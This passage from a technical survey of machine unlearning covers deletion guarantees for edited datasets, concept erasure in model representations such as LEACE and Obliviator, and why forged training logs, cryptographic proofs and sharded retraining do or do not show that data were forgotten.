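The provider chooses two reference curves, f_d for removal and f_c for preservation. The edited data meet the definition if

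T(p, p₁) ≤ f_d and T(p, p₂) ≥ f_c

at every rate of false alarms. A convenient reference is the curve for two unit-variance Gaussians a given distance apart. The provider can then promise, for example, that the edited and unwanted data are at least as easy to tell apart as two bell curves 2.5 apart, and that the edited and wanted data are at least as hard to tell apart as two bell curves 0.5 apart.

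With these references, α and ε are distances instead of nats, and the frontier for Gaussian domains is a straight line:

α = Δ + ε,

where Δ is the distance between the domains in standard deviations. For Δ = 2 and ε = 0.5 it gives α = 2.5. This is the same case as the last row of the first table, since 2.5²/2 = 3.125 and 0.5²/2 = 0.125. For Gaussians the reformulation changes only the units.

Pandey and Kulkarni prove that data that meet their definition also meet Allouah and colleagues' definition, with α and ε equal to the divergences between the reference pairs. They also find the possible region for other families of distributions, including Poisson distributions, which suit counts such as how often a word occurs in a text. Finally, they show how guarantees combine when a provider removes a domain from independent kinds of data. If the edited text and the edited images are each 2 units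 from their unwanted domains, the pair is √8 (about 2.8) units from the unwanted pair. Preservation losses combine in the same way, so two losses of 0.5 make 0.71.

A curve is also harder to satisfy by accident than a KL threshold. Suppose 12 of the 1,200 uniform photographs show a ceremonial helmet that appears nowhere else. If the company deletes only those 12, the edited data give helmets a probability of zero while p₁ gives them 1%, so KL(p₁ ‖ p) is infinite. Taken literally, the KL condition then holds for every α, even though 1,188 uniforms are still in the data. (This can't happen among Gaussians, which give every value some probability.) But at very low false-alarm rates, even the best test still misses nearly 99% of the uniforms, so the edited data would fail to meet a demanding f_d.

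Pandey and Kulkarni state that keeping only the wanted data is suboptimal, because a provider who accepts slightly worse preservation can remove more. This is the same overshoot as before, since anyone who takes the retrained model as the standard would consider keeping only the wanted data correct.

### What the algorithms reach

On the frontier, removal (α) is Δ plus ε. Pandey and Kulkarni can guarantee only Δ minus ε for the two deletion algorithms, and they show that ε can't be made arbitrarily small with a finite number of samples. For example, if there are 1,000 samples from each domain, with means 2 apart, and half of the unwanted ones are deleted at random, the remaining 500 make up a third of the data. They pull the edited mean a third of the way towards the unwanted domain, so ε is 0.67 and α is 1.33, though sampling error makes both slightly worse. The frontier allows an α of 2.67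 for the same ε.

They call this an information-computation gap. Their theorems concern two particular algorithms and don't rule out a fast one that does better, although the name suggests that better results would take too much computing time. Much of the gap arises because both algorithms delete only unwanted examples. A provider could push the mean past 2 by also removing some of the wanted data.

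The two papers also differ on when selective removal helps. Allouah and colleagues claim the largest advantage for domains that are close together. Pandey and Kulkarni find that selective removal has the better preservation guarantee only if the domains are far enough apart and the provider deletes at least about half of the unwanted samples. Both papers compare upper limits on the damage, and the actual damage can be well below them. In the simulation with means 0.5 apart, selective removal clearly did better after deleting only 18%, so the stricter conditions seem to result more from how the guarantee was proved than from selective removal itself.

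### From edited data to a trained model

Both definitions are conditions on data, so editing the data to meet them does not change a classifier that the company has already trained. The edit affects only models later trained on the new data. Its advantage over changing one finished model is that it applies to all of these later models.

Allouah and colleagues prove a guarantee for such models. It concerns log-loss, which is −ln of the probability that a model gives to the correct label. A model with the lowest possible log-loss on the edited data outputs exactly the label probabilities found there. On the unwanted domain, its extra loss compared with the best model for that domain is the average divergence between the two sets of label probabilities. The total divergence KL(p₁ ‖ p) is the sum of this label part and an input part, δ₁, which measures how different the inputs look. It follows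 that

extra loss on the unwanted domain ≥ α − δ₁, and

extra loss on the wanted domain ≤ ε − δ₂,

where δ₂ is the input part of KL(p₂ ‖ p).

The bound for the wanted domain is useful because δ₂ can only lower it, but the bound for the unwanted domain may guarantee nothing. Its error term, δ₁, can be as large as α or larger. Allouah and colleagues argue that δ₁ is under control because it can't exceed KL(p₁ ‖ p), but α is only a minimum for that divergence. If the company deletes all but one of the uniforms, for example, removal is 11.0 nats, but all of it comes from the inputs. The guaranteed extra loss is zero, since an ideal learner could get the right label probabilities even from a domain that rare. A real network would probably learn little from one photograph, but the theorem assumes a model that has reached the exact minimum, which ten passes of training don't achieve.

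The guarantee is strongest when the two domains have similar inputs but different labels. Suppose one group of annotators marked harmless comments in a dialect as toxic, and the provider wants to remove that bias. The comments look the same in both domains, so δ₁ is small and nearly all of α becomes extra loss on the biased labels.

Pandey and Kulkarni's guarantee covers any fixed function of the examples with values between −1 and 1, such as a model's rescaled loss, so it doesn't require an ideal learner. At a preservation distance of 0.5, the function's averages on the edited and wanted data differ by at most 0.39. For removal, a distance of 2.5 ensures that *some* function has averages at least 1.58 apart on the edited and unwanted data. They interpret this as higher loss on the unwanted domain, but that function might only detect uniforms, and a model's loss could still be the same on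 both.

A provider who wants to avoid retraining has to bring the existing model close to one trained on the edited data. The selected examples then become an ordinary forget set for certified removal or another unlearning method. *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes forget sets that resemble the retained data from those that don't, because this affects how much computation approximate unlearning needs. Selective removal picks the examples that resemble the wanted data least, so an estimate of that computation based on random examples may not apply.

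Deleting 3,000 of the 6,000 horses instead of all of them lowers the worst-case bound in Guo and colleagues' method, but only to about 1.6 million, which is still far too large to hide with noise. Even a perfect certificate would show only that the classifier resembles one trained on the other 3,000 horses.

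## Removing a concept from a model's internal representations

A provider can try to make a concept unreadable inside the model instead of editing the data. Suppose the company's classifier turns each photograph into 768 activations before it chooses a label. A verifier with some labelled examples may be able to train a small predictor, called a probe, to tell from the activations whether a photograph shows a police uniform. Concept erasure changes the activations so that such probes fail. (The term also covers methods that stop image generators from drawing something, which researchers judge by the pictures.)

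A representation satisfies the criterion, called guardedness, if no predictor in a given family has a lower average loss at predicting the concept than the best predictor that ignores the representation. Uniforms appear in 2% of the company's photographs, so the best predictor that ignores the representation always predicts a 2% probability, and its average log-loss is 0.098 nats. If any predictor in the family has an average log-loss below 0.098, the representation doesn't guard the concept.

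### From repeated projections to a theorem

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used linear predictors, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. They trained a linear classifier to detect the concept, removed the direction it used from the representation, and repeated this with a new classifier. One round was rarely enough, because the next classifier could often still find part of the concept in another direction. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) trained a linear predictor and a projection against each other instead of repeating rounds. The predictor learns to detect the concept, while the projection, which can remove only a fixed number of directions, learns to prevent this.

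Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, then found that a single projection based on each group's average representation hid gender from linear predictors about as well as 35 rounds of the first method. It also changed the similarities between other words less. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that representations hide a concept from all linear predictors exactly when their average is the same for every value of the concept, which explains why using the averages works.

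For one half of the proof, suppose the average activations are the same for photographs with and without a uniform. The theorem covers losses that are convex in the prediction, such as log-loss. For these losses, replacing every prediction within a group with the group's average prediction can't raise the expected loss. A linear predictor's average prediction over a group equals its prediction for the group's average activations. These are the same for both groups, so the replacement gives every photograph the same prediction. A constant predictor therefore does at least as well as any linear one.

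Now suppose the averages differ. Call them μ₁ with a uniform and μ₀ without, and let p be the share of photographs with one. Start from the constant predictor, which gives every photograph the probability p. The gradient of its log-loss with respect to the weights is

p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁).

This gradient isn't zero, so a small step against it gives a linear predictor that has lower loss than the constant one. Belrose and colleagues also show that the averages are equal exactly when every activation has zero covariance with the concept, and covariance is easy to compute.

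### The smallest edit

The method in the paper, also called LEACE, edits a representation x by the formula

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average of all representations. The matrix W "whitens" the activations, which means that it makes them uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. P keeps only the part that lies along directions correlated with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula then subtracts that part from x. For a yes-or-no concept this simplifies to

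r(x) = x − g · (gᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (gᵀΣ⁻¹g),

where g lists the covariance of each activation with the concept and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The vector g points from one group's average to the other's, and the fraction sets how far to move x along it.

A simple case has two activations. Their average is (1, 0) over the half of the examples that show the concept and (−1, 0) over the other half. Over all examples, each activation has a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1. The formula replaces the first activation with half of the second, so (3, 2) becomes (1, 2). Both averages become (0, 0), and the mean squared change is 1.5. Simply setting the first activation to zero would also make the averages equal, but the mean squared change would be 2. The formula changes the data less because the second activation partly predicts the first.

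LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change of any edit that achieves linear guardedness by multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant. The same formula is best for every distance that comes from an inner product, including ordinary distance and distance in standard deviations. Other kinds of edit can be smaller. For example, shifting each group's average to (0, 0) would make a mean squared change of just 1, but it requires a label for each example, which new photographs don't have.

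For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE removes at most one dimension. Belrose and colleagues also used it to erase part of speech, a concept with 18 values, from the language model BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of the method from "Null It Out" removed 360 and still left part of speech partly readable.

In another test, researchers erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and measured how well a linear classifier could still predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between men and women in the share of correct predictions, combined over all professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158.

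*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) offers a possible explanation. LEACE makes the averages for men and women equal over the whole dataset, but they can still differ among nurses or among surgeons, and the gap is measured within each profession. Similarly, uniforms could still be detectable among photographs of horses after the company had equalised the averages over all 60,000 photographs.

### Four points with equal averages

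A concept can also remain fully present when the averages are equal. Suppose the representations (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are equally common, and the concept is the product of the coordinates' signs, which is positive for the first two and negative for the others. Both groups have the average (0, 0), so no linear predictor can get a lower log-loss than answering "50%" every time. LEACE would leave these data unchanged, even though multiplying the two coordinates recovers the concept without error.

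A neural network can do nearly the same in one layer. Two ordinary units are enough to compute the absolute value of the sum of the coordinates, which is 2 for the positive points and 0 for the negative ones. The layer after an edit can therefore make the concept linearly readable again.

Even for linear predictors, the theorem's guarantee covers only average convex loss, not the number of correct answers. A rule that calls a point positive if its coordinates add up to more than 1 classifies three of the four points correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can also be useful for ranking examples despite equal averages. Suppose a linear score is always 0 for photographs without uniforms, while for those with uniforms it is −1 nine times out of ten and +9 the tenth time. Both averages are 0, but a cut-off at −0.5 finds 90% of the uniforms with no false alarms. A verifier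 should therefore try different cut-offs as well as measure the loss.

To try to deal with later layers, Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of a language model. They fitted each edit to activations already changed by the earlier edits, because edits fitted separately to the original model might not erase the concept completely. Erasing parts of speech this way raised the loss of Meta's LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. For Pythia 6.9B, the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than predicting each token only from how common it is (2.66). Language models evidently depend on part-of-speech information.

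### Guarding against nonlinear predictors

One way to stop nonlinear predictors from recovering a concept is to add nonlinear features and then erase the concept linearly among them. With the product of the coordinates as a third feature, a linear predictor can separate the four points, and a projection can remove that feature. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, did this with kernels, which stand in for very large sets of features. The method protects against predictors that are linear in the chosen features, but Belrose and colleagues point out that this protection had not transferred well to other kernels. *Shielded Representations* (2023) instead trains a neural probe to predict the concept and uses the probe's gradients to move each representation to the probe's decision boundary, then repeats the process with a new probe.

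Both methods address only particular predictors. To rule out every predictor, the edited representations must be statistically independent of the concept, which means that their whole distribution is the same for every value of the concept. Independence also prevents later layers from recovering the concept, provided they compute only from the edited activations.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for a projection that makes the groups' distributions match. They measure the difference between distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy, which Ribero and colleagues used to compare models. With a suitable kernel, this measure is zero only if the distributions are equal. The edit is still linear, so it keeps or discards whole directions, and the provider chooses how many to keep. Equal distributions would also have equal averages, but training matches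 the distributions only approximately, so they also offer a version that applies a form of LEACE before matching.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) to measure how strongly a representation depends on a concept. HSIC sums the squared covariances between nonlinear features of the representation and of the concept, and with suitable kernels it is zero only when the two are independent. Their method, Obliviator, trains a small network to lower HSIC while keeping its output dependent on the original representation and, if available, on the labels of another task. It then transforms the output to make the information worth keeping more prominent, and repeats both steps.

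Obliviator was tested on biographies of people in 28 professions and on tweets labelled by sentiment or by whether they mention another user. The concept to be removed was gender in the biographies and race, which the dataset infers from dialect, in the tweets. On versions of BERT tuned for each task, probes could still predict the concept at 12 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best older method was applied. After Obliviator was applied, their accuracy was close to chance.

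The drop in performance on the other task depended heavily on how strongly the concept was tied to it. The table shows results for tweets represented by DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emoji. Akbari and colleagues changed the share of happy tweets written in African-American English and gave the sad tweets the opposite proportions. They then erased information about race until the best probe identified race correctly only 55% of the time.

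| Happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

When the concept and the task were unrelated, erasure lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. With an 80% skew, it lowered accuracy by 14.6 points. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to skewed samples, which give a poor estimate of the true relationship between concept and task. The skew also limits every method that aims for full independence. With equal numbers of happy and sad tweets and an 80% skew, a predictor whose answers are independent of dialect can be right at most 70% of the time, even if it is given each tweet's true sentiment.

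*MANCE* (2026) points out that Obliviator sometimes returns fewer activations than it receives. A new classifier can be trained on the shorter list, but the next layer of the original network may be unable to use it. The method in *MANCE* can be added to other erasers and keeps their edits close to representations that the model naturally produces.

### How much a perfect edit can keep

Replacing every representation with random numbers would achieve independence but destroy everything else. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much information can survive. Write X for the original representation, C for the concept and Z for the edited representation. Erasure is perfect if the mutual information I(Z; C), the amount that Z reveals about C, is zero. In that case

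I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | C),

where H(X | C) is the uncertainty about X that remains once C is known. If Z reveals nothing about the concept, all it can reveal about X is what X contains beyond the concept.

Suppose there are four equally likely representations, two that occur only with uniforms and two that occur only without them. Identifying one takes 2 bits, 1 of which is the concept. An edit can pair each representation from the first group with one from the second and give both the same output. The output then contains no information about uniforms but keeps the other bit, which is the most any perfect edit can keep.

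This pairing works because the probabilities match. Suppose the two representations with uniforms are equally likely within their group, while the two without have probabilities of 90% and 10%. The same pairing would reveal the concept, because its outputs would be split 50/50 in one group and 90/10 in the other. The paper uses a random mapping for such cases and states that the limit cannot be reached. In this example, the limit is 0.73 bits if the groups are equally common.

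That is true of edits that always give the same output for the same input, but a random edit can still reach the limit if it has more possible outputs. In this example it needs three, which occur 50%, 40% and 10% of the time in both groups. The first representation with a uniform always gets output 1, and the second gets output 2 or 3. Of the representations without a uniform, the 90% one gets output 1 or 2, and the 10% one always gets output 3. The output doesn't reveal whether there is a uniform, but anyone who is told that can use the output to recover the original representation exactly, so the edit keeps the full 0.73 bits.

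Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, propose a method based on two properties. The edited representation should be independent of the concept, and the original should be exactly recoverable from the edited version and the value of the concept. One network makes the edit, and another rebuilds the original. In their terms, an edit is perfectly nonlinearly guarded if it is independent of the concept and keeps at least as much information about the original as any other non-random edit that is independent of the concept. They prove that any edit with both properties meets this definition.

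The theorem assumes that everything else in the representation is independent of the concept. Police uniforms probably break this assumption, since they appear more often with horses and patrol cars than other clothes do. Simai and colleagues accept that when the assumption fails, an edit can't both hide the concept perfectly and keep everything else. In their simulations, small departures from the assumption did little harm. The theorem describes an edit with both properties but doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

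*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* also makes demanding assumptions. The set of representations must be finite, each representation must belong to only one value of the concept, and the provider must know the representations' probabilities. With 768 activations, almost every photograph has its own representation, so the provider has to estimate the probabilities. The paper's experiments used such estimates to erase gender from word representations and religion from OpenAI's representations of online comments. Its method leaked less than earlier ones, but the proof of perfect erasure doesn't cover estimated probabilities.

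Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear predictor from recovering the concept without damaging the representation, unless it uses detailed knowledge of how the data are generated. In the worst case, a network could encode the concept like an encrypted message, and removing it would be at least as hard as decrypting it.

### What a verifier can check

Guardedness has a practical advantage over every definition based on retraining, because a verifier can test it on a single model. For the linear version, the verifier compares the average activations for photographs with and without uniforms. These photographs must not be ones used to fit LEACE, because it makes the averages exactly equal on those examples but only approximately equal on others.

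With 500 new photographs of each kind and activations with a standard deviation of 1, each difference between averages has a standard error of about 0.06. Among 768 activations, roughly 35 would differ by more than two standard errors by chance. The verifier should therefore test all the activations together, for example with a label-shuffling test like the one Ribero and colleagues used.

Independence is harder to test, because a probe may fail even when the concept is still present. When Akbari and colleagues tried a simplified, single-step version of their method, their neural probes performed at chance, but a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, still predicted the concept with about 80% accuracy. After they reduced the number of dimensions, the neural probes did about as well as the support vector machine, which showed that the first neural probes had failed to learn a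 concept that was still there. Akbari and colleagues therefore report the best result from ten probes, though another probe might still do better.

The test also requires at least grey-box access, and its result applies only to the layer the verifier examines. An edit to the last layer before the labels leaves the earlier layers unchanged, as hiding a class does. Someone with the weights can still detect uniforms from those layers or, if the edit is a separate step, delete it and recover the original classifier. Verifiers can also use activations to look for a deleted class, but they usually need a retrained model for comparison.

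Guardedness doesn't require the edited model to resemble a retrained one, and a retrained model may fail the test. A network trained without pictures of police uniforms still learns about dark cloth, caps and badges from other photographs. Its average activations will probably differ between pictures with and without uniforms, and a linear probe could use that difference. Triantafillou and colleagues would still count this network as the correct result of removing the concept. Conversely, a network that gives the same activations for every photograph satisfies guardedness for every concept, but it has also lost all other information about the photographs.

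The criterion therefore suits requests about what information a model may use, such as a rule that a hiring system must not take gender into account. Passing it is little evidence that the company has removed the influence of the photographs it was asked to delete. The company could pass the linear test by adding one LEACE step to a classifier trained on all 1,200 uniforms, without changing any of the original weights.

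## Why the final weights cannot prove that data were forgotten

A model can pass a test on its activations without forgetting any photographs. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even someone who can read every weight can't establish that a model never learned from a particular example.

The argument starts with how a program trains on a batch of photographs. It computes a gradient for each one and uses the average to update the weights. Suppose a model has a single weight, and a batch has two photographs with gradients 1 and 3, which average 2. Two other photographs with gradients of 2 each would move the weight to the same place, so you can't tell from the new weight which pair the program used. If the photographer withdraws the picture with gradient 1, the company can point out that it could have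 reached the same weight without that picture.

### Training logs and forgeability

A verifier might therefore ask for a training log that records the weights before each step, the batch used and the update settings. To check a step, the verifier loads the recorded weights, trains on the recorded batch with the same settings and compares the result with the next weights in the log. The log is valid if the distance between the two is at most ε at every step. This ε is a tolerance for rounding errors and is unrelated to the ε of certified removal.

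A dataset D′ *forges* D if, for every exact log from training on D, there is a valid log that has the same weights at every step and uses only batches from D′. The two datasets are forgeable if each forges the other. If D′ forges D, and the photographer's picture is in D but not in D′, the company could hand over the log that uses D′ and leave its model unchanged.

The main theorem gives a lower limit on the probability that D′ forges D. It assumes that both datasets are independent random samples from the same distribution, that each step averages over b examples, and that the number and length of the logs are finite. Let σ² be the variance of the update from one example, taken at the weights where it is largest. By Chebyshev's inequality, the update from a random batch is within ε of the average update with probability at least 1 − q, where

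q = σ²/(bε²).

Two batches that are both this close to the average are within 2ε of each other. If D′ contains n batches and there are α logs of at most m steps, D′ forges D with a tolerance of 2ε with probability at least

[(1 − q)(1 − qⁿ)]^(mα).

As the batches grow, q approaches zero and this probability approaches 1, however small the tolerance.

The bound is much less informative for ordinary batch sizes. If σ is 0.01 and ε is 0.0001, getting q down to 0.01 takes a batch of a million photographs, and the company has only 60,000. Even with a batch that large, the guaranteed probability for one log of 1,000 steps is only 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. The theorem shows that forgeable datasets exist, but the company's may not be one of them.

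Thudi and colleagues conclude that the same weights can count both as having learned from an example and as not having learned from it, so a provider could meet some definitions of unlearning by doing nothing. They also conclude that a plausible training log doesn't prove retraining. Researchers proposed such logs so that companies could show they had trained a model and not stolen it. A thief, who has only the final weights, would have to invent the whole log, but a provider who wants to avoid a deletion already has a genuine log and only has to change the steps that used the deleted example.

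### How much error a verifier should accept

Thudi and colleagues tested this on LeNet-5, a small network, and MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. They replaced the batches that contained one chosen image, and with batches of 1,000, the error per step was about 10⁻⁶. When the replacements could come from only 1,000 of the images, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴. They considered this low enough to make forging practical, but they didn't measure the error of an honest log.

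Suliman, Halimi and colleagues made that comparison in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). Repeating a training step on a graphics processor usually gives slightly different weights, because the processor may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. They measured this rounding error on four models with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights. At standard 32-bit precision, it never exceeded about 10⁻⁶. For LeNet it was about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of processor and 10⁻⁷ on another, so an error of 10⁻⁶ in a forged step would be 10 to 100 times larger than the rounding error.

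They also ran the published forging attacks. When the attacker had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error at 32-bit precision. When the attacker had to replace only one example, that ratio varied from about 10 to nearly 100,000. It was lowest for examples the model already classified confidently, because their gradients are close to zero and hardly affect the average. But a provider has to replace the example in every pass through the data, including the early ones, when its gradient is still large.

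A tolerance loose enough to allow for honest errors can also let forged logs pass. Many companies train at lower precision to save time, and in one such format, bfloat16, honest errors reached 0.0006. With one example to replace in a batch of 100, forged errors in that format were about as large as honest ones or ten times larger. But a strict tolerance can reject honest providers. A verifier who allows only 10⁻⁸, the error on its own processor, might reject a genuine LeNet log from another type of processor, since Suliman and colleagues saw errors of up to 10⁻⁶ between the two types.

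In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) reply to the original argument by requiring an exact match. They give conditions that a verifier can check quickly on the weights at a particular step. If the conditions hold, no other set of samples from the data gives exactly the same update. The conditions held at every step the team sampled, including steps that the earlier method classed as forgeable. The team also found that small errors grow during training until the final models clearly differ.

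A verifier can reasonably demand an exact match if it has the provider's hardware and software. Using special settings that fix the order of the additions, Suliman and colleagues got no error on the same type of processor, but an error of 10⁻⁶ on a different one. The growth of errors gives a verifier only limited help. If the verifier checks one step at a time, each check starts from the logged weights, so errors don't accumulate. If it repeats the whole training run, an honest provider's rounding errors grow too.

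Nobody has settled whether an attacker could forge a step exactly with data from outside the training set. For fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues prove that two different examples never have the same gradient if each has a single definite label. Different batches can have the same average gradient, but the proof of this allows pixel values that no image file can store. The team conjectures that finding such a batch of valid images is computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports the view that suitable data are rare by bounding the volume of inputs that could imitate a given gradient. However, a small volume implies a small probability only under further assumptions about how the data are distributed.

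These replies make logs better evidence than Thudi and colleagues suggested, at least for a verifier who knows how much error to expect, but they don't help a verifier who has only the final weights.

### Why definitions over distributions survive

Thudi and colleagues' first conclusion invalidates definitions of unlearning that accept any weights retraining could have produced, such as Cao and Yang's rule. They claim that it invalidates every definition of approximate unlearning that refers to the weights, but it does not invalidate exact unlearning or certified removal, which are defined by comparing the probabilities of all possible outcomes.

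Suppose there are four photographs, with gradients 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the program picks two at random and averages their gradients. The average is 1.5, 2 or 2.5, each with probability one-third. If the company deletes the photograph with gradient 1, the average is 2 with probability one-third and 2.5 with probability two-thirds. An average of 2 is equally likely with either dataset, so observing it gives no evidence about the deletion. But the two distributions differ, and an average of 1.5 can no longer occur after the deletion. A company that always kept its old model would therefore fail the definition of exact unlearning, even though retraining without the photograph could have produced some of the same models.

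Thudi and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that a provider could make the distributions match by choosing the probabilities with which it draws the replacement batches. This requires a replacement for every possible batch, which the example doesn't have. The provider would also have to calculate the probabilities from the original dataset, including the deleted photograph. But exact unlearning compares the model with one from the company's normal training algorithm, and even the looser certificates require a reference algorithm that uses only the retain set.

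The definitions over distributions therefore remain coherent, but a provider can't prove that it meets them with one finished model. Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods have rigorous guarantees, but add that the provider still needs to show that it ran the certified algorithm.

### Whether a whole class has substitutes

The theorem doesn't apply directly to removing all horses, because a collection without horses no longer comes from the same distribution as the original. In a standard classifier, some steps also provably have no close substitute.

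The last layer of such a classifier adds an adjustable number, called a bias, to the score of each class. With the usual log-loss, the gradient of the loss on one photograph with respect to the horse bias is p − y, where p is the probability the model gives to "horse" and y is 1 for a horse and 0 for anything else. In a batch without horses, every y is 0 and every p is above 0, so a plain gradient step always lowers the horse bias. Early in training, p is about 0.1 for every photograph. A batch of 100 photographs with 20 horses then has an average gradient of 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, which raises the horse bias by 0.001 at a learning rate of 0.01. Any batch without horses would lower the bias instead, so the resulting bias would differ by more than 0.001, which is over 1,000 times the error that Thudi and colleagues reported for a single image.

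Experiments by Suliman and colleagues support this, since forging errors rose quickly as the attacker had to replace a larger share of a batch. It is therefore probably harder to forge a log that omits a whole class than one that omits a single example. A concept without its own label is probably easier to hide than a class. If the company withdraws its pictures of mounted police, it still has thousands of other pictures labelled "horse" that push the weights in similar directions.

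The final weights still do not prove that the class is gone, because the company could hide it, for example by lowering the horse bias by hand.

### Retraining on separate shards

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure. The provider needs a procedure that removes the influence of the data, and outsiders need evidence that the provider used it.

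SISA, the scheme of separately trained shards that Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and others developed, fits the first requirement well because the models never exchange updates. SISA also divides each shard into slices. The program adds these to the training data one at a time and saves the weights before each addition. To delete a photograph, the company goes back to the weights saved before that photograph's slice was added and repeats the training from there without the photograph.

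This saves more work when the deleted photographs are in fewer shards. Suppose the company has 20 shards of 3,000 photographs each. If the photographer's 100 pictures are spread at random, a given shard has only a 0.6% chance of containing none of them, so the company will probably have to retrain all 20 models. It could avoid this by putting all her pictures in one shard from the start.

Even slicing does not help with deleting the 6,000 horses, because the first slice of every shard almost certainly contains a horse. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still develops a series of SISA variants for deleting classes, because retraining a whole network for each deleted class takes a lot of computation.

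SISA can also reduce accuracy, since each model learns from only part of the data. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), SISA stays accurate on simple tasks but needs methods such as transfer learning on harder ones. Transfer learning starts from a network already trained on other data, so the company then has to make sure that the earlier data didn't include what it is supposed to delete.

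According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee of exact unlearning also requires that people's deletion requests not depend on the models they have seen. If people withdraw their photographs because of the published model's output about them, their requests may depend on how the company split the data into shards. The paper also provides deletion guarantees for such requests, using a modified scheme that selects the shards independently of one another.

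### Proofs that the procedure ran

Cryptography can supply the evidence that the provider carried out the procedure. The provider first publishes a commitment to its training data, a short code that hides the data but prevents the provider from changing them later without detection. It commits to the model in the same way. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof of training, which convinces a verifier that the committed model came from running a stated training procedure on the committed data, without revealing the model or the data. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023) notes that such proofs are extremely slow to generate with general-purpose proof systems.

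Eisenhofer and colleagues applied the idea to deletion in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022). The provider keeps one list of hashes, or digital fingerprints, for the training data and another for deleted records. When someone withdraws a record, the provider moves its hash to the second list and retrains the model. It then proves that the new model was trained on the data in the first list and that the withdrawn record's hash is in the second. The proofs are SNARKs, which are short and quick to check.

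Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, criticise this design on several points. It works only when every training step uses the whole dataset, and it reveals how many records people have withdrawn. Each deletion also changes the computation that the provider has to prove, which can require a new setup. Their own system keeps the committed dataset fixed and multiplies each example's contribution to the gradient by a hidden bit, which is 0 if the example has been deleted and 1 otherwise. The company could delete all the horses by setting 6,000 bits to zero. (What the paper itself calls class-level unlearning is different, because it corrects labels and keeps the examples.)

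The published measurements are for very small models. On a desktop-class processor with 16 GB of memory, proving one training step on 50 examples took 0.37 seconds for a linear model with four features and 0.94 seconds for a neural network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs. The proof was 192 bytes long and took 0.2 seconds to check, after a one-off setup of 8.9 seconds.

Proving time grows in proportion to the number of training steps. A hundred passes through 60,000 examples in batches of 50 take 120,000 steps, which would take about 31 hours to prove for the small network. That network has about 40 weights, whereas the ResNet-18 that Siddiqui and colleagues tested has about 11 million. SISA would reduce the work, because the provider needs new proofs only for the shards it retrains.

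Specialised hardware avoids the need for computationally demanding proofs. *Proof of Unlearning* (2022), by Weng and colleagues, runs SISA inside Intel's SGX, a protected area of the processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. They trained a network with two fully connected layers on one shard of a purchase dataset. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip, whereas Eisenhofer and colleagues rely on cryptography.

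*ZK-APEX* (2025) calls proofs of full retraining impractical and instead proves that a provider ran an approximate method. The method removes information about a class from models that users have adapted with their own private data. The proof shows that the provider made the stated change to the weights, but checking whether that change brings the model close to a retrained one requires a certificate or an audit.

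### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of training solves the problem of rounding errors because it concerns exact arithmetic. But Wang and colleagues point out that it still lets a provider choose batches whose updates imitate those from the deleted data. With 1,024 examples and one deletion, there are about 3.3 × 10²³ possible batches of ten. They propose drawing the batches with a verifiable random function, which produces random numbers along with a proof that the provider didn't choose them. The provider then gets only 103 batches in each pass through the data.

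Random batches don't help if the dataset still contains a near-copy of the deleted example. Suppose a colleague of the photographer uploaded almost the same picture. The company can delete hers, retrain honestly and produce a valid proof, but the model will still learn much the same thing from the copy. Wang and colleagues propose a second proof that flags remaining examples whose gradients are very close to that of the deleted one. They leave open what to do with the flagged examples. The copy may belong to someone who wants it to stay in the training data, and if flagged examples were deleted automatically, a malicious user could get other people's data removed.

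The proof also covers only what the provider has declared. If training starts from weights already trained on the deleted data, the data's influence will remain even if every later step is correct, so the verifier has to check that the starting weights were random. The provider may also have kept the old model. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that no mechanism exists to verify that users receive the updated model.

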